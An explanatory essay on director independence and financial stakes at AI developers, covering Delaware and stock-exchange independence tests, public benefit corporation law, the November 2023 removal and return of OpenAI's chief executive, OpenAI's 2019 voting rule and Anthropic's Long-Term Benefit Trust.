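# Directors with no financial stake and directors who are employees: board independence and safety at AI developers

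## What it means for a director to be independent

A corporation's board of directors holds final legal authority over it. At most companies, who sits on the board matters chiefly to shareholders, but at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic it matters to other people too, because both companies profess a mission to benefit humanity and rely on their directors to protect that mission when it conflicts with profit. Some of those directors are founders or executives whose wealth rises with the share price. Others have no job at the company, and a few have had no shares in it either. People who argue over which kind of director should have the last word on safety usually say they want "independent" directors, but they often mean different things by the word.

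### What a board does, and for whom

Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the business and affairs of a corporation under the direction of its board. In practice the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, set executives' pay and approve the largest decisions, while managers run the company from day to day. A majority of the directors at a valid meeting can bind the company, and the board may delegate most of its powers to a committee. Directors may also rely in good faith on what officers and employees report to them. Outside directors, who hold no job at the company, usually learn about its products from the people who built them.

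Directors don't have to own shares. Whoever holds a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove them, with or without cause. But a charter can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used such a provision to let a trust elect most of its board.

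Directors owe the corporation a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, the corporation's interests means the shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this advances those interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026). A board that delays a product because it might hurt strangers therefore needs a reason tied to shareholder value. Such a reason is often easy to find, since a harmful product can lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

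A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, and they may not pay its surplus to private owners. Delaware applies much the same rules to a nonprofit's board as to a company's, with members in place of shareholders. Many charities have no voting members, so their directors choose their own successors and nobody outside the board can vote them out, although a state attorney general can take them to court. A nonprofit may still control a business, as the OpenAI Foundation does by appointing the directors of the company that sells ChatGPT.

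### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation has shareholders and seeks profit, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The statute sets no weights for these interests, so directors have wide discretion to favour one over another.

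Directors also have strong legal protection whether they favour shareholders or the public. They owe no legal duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed and disinterested and is not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported an offer price of $83 for Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, at which $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. Someone who had been harmed by a model but owned no shares could not bring this kind of suit. The law thus permits a board to hold back a dangerous product at the shareholders' expense, but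 does very little to make it do so.

A recent case shows why it matters whether directors are disinterested. In 2025, MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their studies, approved a swap of debt for shares. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton, the swap would raise two lenders' combined holding from 25% to nearly 85% and dilute the other shareholders. A special committee of disinterested directors had approved it. Other shareholders sued, relying partly on the Revlon doctrine, which requires a board that sells control of a company to seek the best price it can reasonably get. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery judge concluded that Revlon does not set the standard of conduct for directors of a public benefit corporation, since they must weigh more than price.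 He also found that the shareholders had not pleaded enough facts to overcome the directors' statutory protection. That protection would have been much harder to claim if the directors who approved the swap had stood to gain from it personally.

Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself create a conflict of interest for a director in a balancing decision, unless it would create one at an ordinary company. A director who owns shares can therefore weigh the public's safety against the shareholders' returns.

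### Pay in shares, and how staff turn it into cash

Directors who also work for an AI developer usually hold a lot of stock, because these companies pay their staff partly in it. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, so it gains value only if the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, which the company delivers once the employee has stayed for a set period or some other condition is met. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units in addition to a much larger number of ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Below, "stake" means shares, options or promised shares whose value moves with the company's.

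Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market for them and the company can usually restrict private sales. The common remedy is a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself offer to buy employees' shares at a fixed price during a limited period, often with a cap on how much each person may sell. The price tends to follow the latest valuation. A tender offer gives everyone who plans to sell a reason to dislike bad news in the weeks before it closes. An employee-director may both approve the sale as a director and sell their own shares in it.

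A stock-market listing gives shareholders a permanent market for their shares, but most of Anthropic's existing holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days before they can sell freely, and the founders and largest holders face one of up to 365 days. Employees other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Each founder also sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering itself, worth about $280 million at the offer price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* put the seven founders' combined stake at roughly $150 billion and predicted that the listing would make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Even a director with no shares would therefore face employees who have a lot of money at stake in the board's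 decisions.

### Working for the company and owning part of it

In ordinary usage, people don't distinguish between whether a director works for the company and whether he or she owns part of it. A director who depends on the chief executive for a salary can own no stock, and one who answers to nobody in management can own millions of dollars of it.

| | No stake | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| **No job at the company** | Helen Toner, researcher and OpenAI director until November 2023 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis and Anthropic director (176,050 shares) |
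| **Job at the company** | Sam Altman, chief executive and director of OpenAI, as of 2023 (no shares held directly) | Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic and chair of its board (about 238 million shares after the listing) |

The figures for the two Anthropic entries come from Financial Express and include restricted stock units and, in Amodei's case, some options and units that belong to her husband. The OpenAI entries describe 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. OpenAI said that year that its independent directors held no equity and that Altman held none directly. That statement does not cover his small interest through an investment fund or his investments in other companies.

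Some directors don't fit neatly into the grid. Yasmin Razavi, an Anthropic director, is a general partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm whose funds own Anthropic shares. She has no shares in her own name and disclaims ownership of the funds' holdings, so a list of directors' shares shows zero for her. But partners in a venture firm ordinarily earn a share of its funds' profits, so it would be odd to call her a no-stake director. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is hard to classify for a different reason. He holds 9,410 restricted stock units, and a donor-advised fund that he set up (an account whose money must go to charity) expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's stock. If the fund bought shares and their price rose, he would have more to give to charity, but those shares would not add to his own wealth. Whether such a holding counts as a stake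 depends on how one fears a stake will affect a director's judgment.

### The stock exchanges' test

American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but exempt companies that one holder or group controls. The rule reflects an old worry that a board full of the chief executive's subordinates and friends will not supervise managers who run a public company with other people's money. The test for independence therefore measures a director's distance from management.

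Under the NYSE's (2026) manual for listed companies, a director is independent only if the board determines that they have no material relationship with the company, either directly or through an organisation that deals with it. Some facts disqualify a director regardless of the board's view. These include having been employed by the company within the last three years, having received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it in any twelve months of that period (excluding fees for board service), and currently working for a business whose dealings with the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater. A close relative's position can also disqualify a director.

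The list deliberately omits share ownership. The NYSE explains that, because its concern is independence from management, it does not treat "ownership of even a significant amount of stock, by itself" as a bar. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, takes the same approach in its Rule 5605. Employees cannot qualify as independent, and the board must judge whether any other relationship would interfere with a director's independent judgment, but share ownership alone does not prevent a finding of independence. This is sensible for the exchanges' purpose, since an investor with a large holding has good reason to watch the managers closely. But the holding is no safeguard if the worry is that managers and investors will both want to sell something dangerous.

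### Delaware's test

Delaware's courts judge a director's independence separately for each decision, so a director may be independent for one vote but not the next. Section 144 of the Delaware Code covers transactions between a company and its directors or officers, or businesses in which they have an interest. If the directors know the material facts, and a majority of the disinterested ones approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a court may not undo it or award damages against a director because of the conflict. If most of the board has a conflict, this protection applies only if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves or recommends the deal. Approval by the disinterested shareholders, or proof that the deal was fair, also protects it.

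Until recently the section had no definition of a disinterested director, and judges worked out the meaning case by case. The legislature supplied one in amendments that took effect on March 25, 2025, though it remains unclear how much of the earlier case law they displace, as Haynes Boone's *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform* observes. A disinterested director now has to meet three conditions:

- He or she is not a party to the transaction.
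- He or she has no material interest in it.
- He or she has no material relationship, such as a family, financial or employment tie, with somebody who does.

The definition of "material interest" matters most for AI safety. It covers a benefit that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity, but excludes one that would "devolve on the corporation or the stockholders generally". If Anthropic sold new shares to Spark Capital on special terms, Razavi's position at Spark would count against her. But if a model release raised the value of every Anthropic share by a tenth, her firm's gain would not count against her, because all the other shareholders would gain in proportion.

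The 2025 amendments also tie this test to the exchanges' test. Once the board of a listed company has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, which concern distance from management, the law presumes that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger must produce "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption.

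A Meta shareholder argued in the Court of Chancery that large shareholdings are in themselves a conflict of interest. The complaint in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* alleged that Meta's leaders had raised the company's value at the expense of the wider economy, and that their concentrated shareholdings gave them a reason to do so. On this theory, the defendants would have had to prove that their decisions were entirely fair. The judge dismissed the case. The plaintiff spoke for investors with diversified portfolios and the case was not about AI, but his argument resembles the worry about a risky AI release, in which the company's owners keep the gain and other people bear much of the harm.

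### California's limit on paid insiders

Charity law addresses a different risk, that people paid by a charity will run it for their own benefit. California's *Corporations Code section 5227* allows no more than 49% of a charity's directors to be "interested persons", meaning anyone the charity has paid for services as an employee or contractor within the previous twelve months, and their close relatives. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count. On a board of seven, at most three members may be interested persons.

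Section 5227 is in the part of the California code on "nonprofit public benefit corporations", which are charities, unlike Delaware's for-profit "public benefit corporations". The section does not mention shares, presumably because a charity has none to give. This leaves a gap when a charity controls a business, because a director who owned a fortune in the subsidiary's stock but took no pay from the charity would not be an interested person under the section's wording. It is unclear from the text whether California's limit applies to a charity with a Delaware charter, such as OpenAI's.

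### A director who passes and still gains

Suppose an outside director of a listed AI developer owns 176,050 shares, the same number as Narasimhan. At Anthropic's first-day closing price of $97.17, they are worth about $17.1 million. The company has a new model ready, but its safety staff report that the model can help an amateur attack computer networks and that the safeguards need three more months of work. A rival is about to launch a similar product. The director expects the share price to rise by 10% if the board releases the model now and to fall by 10% if it waits.

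The vote is worth about $3.4 million to the director, who has never worked for the company and takes only the usual fees. The exchange's rules therefore let the board call the director independent. The gain goes to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so it is not a material interest under Delaware's definition. If the company is a public benefit corporation, the shares alone create no conflict under section 365(c). None of these rules requires recusal (withdrawal from the vote).

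The director may still vote to wait. A disaster after the release could cost shareholders far more than 10%, so a director who thinks that likely also has a financial reason for caution. But the share price reflects only harm that costs the company money, through lawsuits, lost customers or a government ban. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker bears the loss itself unless someone can make the developer pay.

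A director with 9,410 restricted stock units, the number Hastings holds, would gain about $180,000 from the same vote, and one with Daniela Amodei's holding would gain about $4.6 billion. She could not pass the exchange's test because she is an employee, yet in a vote on whether to release the model, Delaware's definition would not treat the rise in the value of her shares as a material interest either.

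## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. Three of the four directors who voted for this neither worked for the company nor owned shares in it. By the following Tuesday, the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted for his dismissal were leaving the board. People on opposite sides of the argument over who should sit on an AI developer's board often cite those five days.

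### Six directors and four votes

In November 2023, a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. Neither staff nor investors such as Microsoft could vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. A majority of the directors could remove any other director without notice or a formal meeting. Three directors had resigned earlier that year, leaving six.

| Director | Job at OpenAI | Stake in 2023 | Part in the vote |
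|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None held directly | Lost his job and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | President, and chair of the board | Not stated at the time | Lost his seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Voted for removal |
| Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora | None | None | Voted for removal |
| Tasha McCauley, technology entrepreneur | None | None | Voted for removal |
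| Helen Toner, researcher at Georgetown University | None | None | Voted for removal |

The entries for the last three directors come from OpenAI's (2023) announcement of the dismissal. Sutskever disclosed his stake at a trial in 2026, according to Particle News' *Nadella backs OpenAI's profit pivot as Sutskever details case against Altman*.

The three outside directors made up only half of the board, so they could not dismiss Altman without the vote of an employee-director. Sutskever, who had a financial stake, voted with them.

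The board said it had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered its work. It gave no other reason and no examples. In the announcement, the board restated OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity but did not mention any dispute over product safety. The directors also said that Brockman would keep his job and report to the new chief executive, so they evidently expected him to stay.

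### From Friday to Tuesday

Brockman resigned the same day. Three senior researchers followed him, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, as SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported. The board had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

By Saturday Microsoft was preparing to hire anyone who left OpenAI. It had pledged up to $13 billion to the company and supplied the computing power that ran its models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

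On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. That night the directors turned him down and replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft publicly committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

On Monday, the staff responded with a letter to the board. The signatories wrote that they might resign and join Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board that year. They did not ask for seats for employees or investors. The published copy had 599 signatures, and about 700 people had signed when Silicon Republic reported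 on it. By the end of the day, 747 out of 770 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

Others pressed the board at the same time. OpenAI's venture capital investors explored legal action, though it is unclear what claim they could have brought against the directors of a charity. The investor Vinod Khosla called on Shear to quit. Customers enquired at Anthropic and at Cohere, another AI developer, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers. The directors looked for alternatives. Toner told the court that they discussed a merger with Anthropic, with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a possible head of OpenAI (Lopatto, 2026).

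The outside directors kept their majority after Sutskever changed his mind. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four directors, and the other three could still outvote him. Nobody had the legal power to remove them. They held out through Monday, and on Tuesday 21 November they agreed to a settlement.

### The share sale that the dismissal put at risk

OpenAI's staff had money at stake that weekend beyond their salaries. In October, Fortune (2023) had reported that the company was negotiating a tender offer that valued it at $86 billion. According to Ben's Bites' *Open AI share sale will continue*, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital would buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and other holders, and the valuation was more than three times that of eight months before. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier valuation now had roughly $3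 million on paper and a chance to sell some of them.

If the 770 employees had split the $1 billion sale equally, each would have received about $1.3 million. The real amounts must have varied widely, since early employees held more and former employees could sell too. The sale covered little more than 1% of the company's value. Most of what the staff owned would have stayed in OpenAI shares, so they had an even larger interest in the company's value after the sale.

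Altman's dismissal threatened both the planned sale of OpenAI shares and the price sellers would get. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the tender offer was in its final stages and could have closed as early as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told the reporters that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. Some investors dropped out. After Altman returned, others covered their part of the deal and OpenAI gave staff an extra month to decide whether to sell, according to TipRanks' *OpenAI plans share sale valuing company at about $86B, Bloomberg says*. The sale's prospects worsened when he left and recovered when he returned, as one would expect if investors thought the company was worth much less without him.

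### Why 747 people signed

In a spring 2024 article on Anthropic's structure, Time attributed Altman's return to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff "who held valuable equity in the company". Employees had a financial reason to sign the letter calling for his return, but it is harder to establish whether that reason influenced them.

Microsoft's offer meant that employees could resign with little financial loss. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had estimated it would cost nearly $25 billion to hire Altman, his leadership team and many of the staff while matching the pay and equity they expected at OpenAI. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives the figure as up to $29 billion. Either sum is many times the size of the tender offer. An employee who knew of the plan could expect to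 do well if Altman returned or if everyone left for Microsoft, but not by staying at an OpenAI that most colleagues had abandoned. However, the letter mentions only an assurance of jobs at Microsoft, and it is unclear how many signatories knew on Monday that the company was prepared to match their equity as well. The signatories also wrote only that they "may choose to resign", so signing did not commit them to leaving.

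Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had made an offer and when leaving could have cost them a good deal. They seem to have acted more out of loyalty to Altman, or outrage on his behalf, than out of concern for the share price, although they may have guessed that investors would back whatever he did next. Altman, who held no shares directly, testified that he could have made a lot of money and had a much easier life at Microsoft, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. He had an interest in saying so, but Microsoft had offered him a job.

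Murati's case suggests that fear for the company was a motive for wanting Altman back. Her name came first on the letter that OpenAI employees (2023) sent to the board. Yet she said in sworn testimony that Altman created chaos, told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. She still wanted him back because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A shareholder would want to prevent that, but so would someone who cared about the work or about colleagues' jobs.

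Most of the letter is about the directors' conduct. The signatories complained about how the board had removed the two men, its failure to support its allegations with evidence, and its replacement of Murati after two days. PYMNTS reported that even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, said the process had "seriously damaged our trust". The employees were also angry that, by their account, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If a director said this, it was a defensible reading of the board's duty to a charity's purpose, but people who had spent years building the company and owned part of it took it as proof that the board was unfit to run it.

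Employees may also have signed because everyone around them was signing. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Her claim is hard to check, but when colleagues can see who hasn't signed, the last few hundred face pressure to sign.

Each of these motives would have led people to sign, and many people probably had several. Comparing the shareholdings of those who signed with the shareholdings of those who refused would not help much, because only 23 refused. The letter is good evidence that almost nobody with a stake in OpenAI was willing to side openly with the board, but it does little to show that the stakes were the reason.

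### The settlement and Microsoft's part in it

The new board consisted of Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Microsoft could send a non-voting observer, and the board promised an independent review. Altman and Taylor announced these terms to the staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, where Altman also said that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers.

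This board was more independent of management than the one it replaced, since none of its members worked for OpenAI, while half of the old directors had. The larger change was in the backgrounds of the outside directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified at the trial that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety, according to Piedmont Exedra.

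Microsoft, which in January 2023 had projected a return of $92 billion on its investment, had a say in choosing OpenAI's new directors. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed two candidates, Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and the venture capitalist Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. He told the court that he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". According to GeekWire, he explained that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Both statements can be true, but the directors were trying to stop their staff from leaving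 for Microsoft, so they were in a poor position to ignore its chief executive.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He said he made the offer to the staff because he feared they would leave in large numbers and end up with recruiters or at a rival company. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board, but Toner testified that its offer "changed the calculus for us" because it made the employees' threat much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

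### The outside review and the former directors' account

A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the promised review and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not a full report.

WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about the safety or security of products, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The firm found that the directors had accurately stated their reasons on 17 November and had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised them for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners,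 and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not foreseen that the dismissal might destabilise the company.

After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat. The two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board under the settlement that reinstated Altman, and a finding that he should be removed would have undone that settlement. This warrants some caution about the conclusion, especially as outsiders cannot read the evidence behind it. Not all the findings favored Altman, however. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

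The former directors have since disputed that their decision had little to do with safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had, among other things, given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. McCauley testified in the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, went to trial. She described resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders, and said that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them. She tied this to safety, where she expected the stakes to rise sharply. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly said that he was unaware of them or asked to see the specific testimony. The trial didn't settle who was right, because the jury found that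 Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

The two accounts overlap. Outside directors who stop believing the chief executive can no longer judge whether the company is being careful, so the loss of trust was also a safety problem. But the directors did not dismiss Altman to stop the release of a particular model, though the episode is often retold that way. It therefore reveals little about whether directors without shares would give up a large profit to avoid releasing a dangerous product.

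### A weak structure or a badly handled dismissal

The simplest reading of the five days is that directors without financial stakes removed the chief executive and people with stakes reversed the decision. If so, the structure was weak from the start, because the board could dismiss a chief executive but could not make anyone work for his successor. OpenAI's value lay largely in a few hundred people whom rivals wanted to hire. Its largest investor could afford to employ them all, and a charity's board had nothing comparable to offer. In an Economist article quoted by Time, Toner and McCauley similarly argued that self-regulation by AI companies will prove unenforceable under the pressure of profit, so governments must take an active part.

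The other reading is that the directors had enough power but used it badly. They did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side or check their personnel files, as Toner acknowledged in court, and they did not consult Microsoft. They replaced their first interim chief executive within two days. They never gave the staff evidence for their central charge, and Nadella said that he could not get a straight answer from them either. If the board had completed an inquiry, won over a successor and explained its decision on the first day, it might have kept many of the people who signed the letter.

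Either a weak structure or a poorly prepared board would have led to a staff revolt and a retreat, and OpenAI may well have had both in November 2023. Murati's testimony gives some support to each explanation. She had seen some of the conduct that troubled the directors and still wanted Altman back, which suggests that evidence alone would not have been enough to sustain their decision to remove him. But she also pressed them for a fuller justification, so perhaps a better case would have persuaded her.

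## The case for directors with no shares and no job at the company

The three outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, by the company's design. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2017 Altman explained that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the company's restructuring by lawyers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, later quoted this remark. When OpenAI brought in investors in 2019, it tried to keep some decisions from directors who would profit from them.

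### OpenAI's 2019 voting rule

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power it wanted, so it set up a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees became limited partners, who could share in the profits but did not govern the business. OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and that "only board members without such stakes can vote" on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts to investors and employees.

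The voting limit matters because a minority can decide the outcome when the rest of the board is divided. OpenAI's board had eight members in March 2019, so up to three could hold stakes. Suppose three did and all wanted a payout, and two of the other five supported it. If everyone voted, the payout would pass five to three. Under the rule, only the five without stakes would vote, and it would fail three to two.

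The rule limited voting only for directors with a financial stake, so an employee without one could vote on everything. Altman, who ran the company but held no shares in it directly, was presumably free to vote on payouts. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the board while his charitable foundation was one of the partnership's investors, and OpenAI did not explain whether that gave him a stake. It also did not say who would decide when interests "may conflict". Sutskever, who had a stake, voted on Altman's dismissal, so the board apparently did not think the rule covered the choice of chief executive.

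OpenAI limited the size of the stakes too. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if this cost them some or all of their money.

When Altman testified to Congress in May 2023, he listed the independent directors' lack of equity among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. OpenAI has since adopted a different test. According to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware required that most directors of OpenAI Group be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. This test excludes employees, which the 2019 rule did not, but the Group's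 own board decides who meets it, including whether owning shares is a disqualifying interest.

### Anthropic's reasons for choosing trustees without shares

Anthropic gave a more theoretical justification in 2023, when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It started from the economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that a deal has for someone who never agreed to it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that reflect the risks they run, but members of the public who never deal with the company cannot. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities, from economic disruption to "fundamental threats to humanity", and thought that laws and social norms had not caught up with them.

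Anthropic says ordinary directors have little reason to take such harm into account, because they answer only to shareholders and are often paid in shares. Becoming a public benefit corporation had not changed those incentives, so Anthropic created a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company and gave it the power to eventually elect most of the board. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic said the trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service.

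This requirement does not apply to the directors, and some of them, such as Narasimhan, own shares. Anthropic's theory is that directors will take the public's interests seriously if people without a stake can remove them.

### The argument from charity law

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), a paper by three scholars of nonprofit law, reaches a similar position but starts from the loyalty that a charity's directors owe to its purpose. OpenAI had put its charitable purpose first on paper. It warned investors that the company might never make a profit and advised them to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

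Aprill and colleagues argued that such terms are worthless unless the directors honour them, because few other people could enforce them. Regulators had depleted budgets, and Delaware rarely interfered with nonprofits. It was unclear whether anyone except a director, a former director or a state attorney general could bring a claim. A breach would also be hard to detect. If the business owed the charity a yearly payment, anyone could check whether it had paid, but there is no comparable way to check whether it is keeping people safe from AI.

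What directors stand to gain matters because so much depends on them. Aprill and colleagues judged that the directors who dismissed Altman, most of whom had no stake, were doing their duty if they were asking whether he ran the business for its charitable purpose. Aprill and colleagues gave less weight to the employees' letter because its signatories had shares to sell.

### Four premises and the objections to them

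Together these reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. Some decisions that make AI safer cost the developer money.
2. A stake makes part of that cost the director's own.
3. People misjudge risks from which they profit.
4. Removing the stake removes the bias.

If all four are true, no-stake directors should decide the questions where safety and profit conflict. Similar reasoning counts against directors who work at the company, because their salaries and careers depend on its success and usually on the chief executive's goodwill.

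Anthropic has disputed that safety usually costs money. It said that in most day-to-day decisions the public benefit does not conflict with commercial success, since safety research needs the most advanced models and building those takes plenty of revenue. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the company's outside lawyers, likewise reported in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its founders believed safety and profit "go hand in hand". But Anthropic claimed only that this was usually so, which leaves cases where a director's financial stake could do harm. It justified the Trust by the possibility of extreme events, when the wish to be first to market might compete with the need to test a model for catastrophic risks.

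Anthropic repeated the point in its prospectus, warning investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests and reduce the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also said that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported. Companies list many remote possibilities in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings show only that Anthropic thinks a conflict could arise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi thought that the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

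A founder can lose a lot of money when the share price falls. Dario Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express. At the offer price of $83, each 1% fall would have cost him about $200 million on paper. Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but his remaining fifth would still lose about $40 million for each 1% fall. The pledge may even add to the temptation to protect the share price, because a founder who plans to give the money away can believe that a higher price is good for the world. These losses may mean little to somebody who would still have $20 billion, but that objection is much stronger for a wealthy outside director with a small holding, such as Hastings.

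Nobody can measure exactly how dangerous a new model is, so bias can affect directors' judgement. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it ought to restrict. When the evidence is unclear, a director who hopes that a model is safe can honestly come to believe it. The main objection is that owners have a strong reason to get the answer right, and somebody whose fortune depends on the company may study its risks more closely than a director who collects a fee. This is plausible for risks that would ruin the company, but not for harm that would never affect the share price. Experience won't quickly correct directors who underestimate the risk either, because a rare disaster may not occur in a long run of releases,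 even if every one was riskier than they thought. Evidence is needed to establish whether people with stakes misjudge risk in this way.

The claim that removing the stake removes the bias is the easiest to attack, because directors care about more than shares. They may value their fees, their standing or their friendships with executives, or do business with the company through another firm. Not for Private Gain complained that OpenAI counted some directors as independent despite such business ties. The organisation a director serves may also have a stake. The OpenAI Foundation has a warrant that will bring it extra shares if the Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not for Private Gain warned that this would lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. One can reply that personal wealth is probably a stronger motive than a charity's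 endowment, so removing a director's own stake still helps. This reply supports only the weaker premise that removing the stake reduces the bias, but that is enough for the argument as long as nothing worse replaces the stake.

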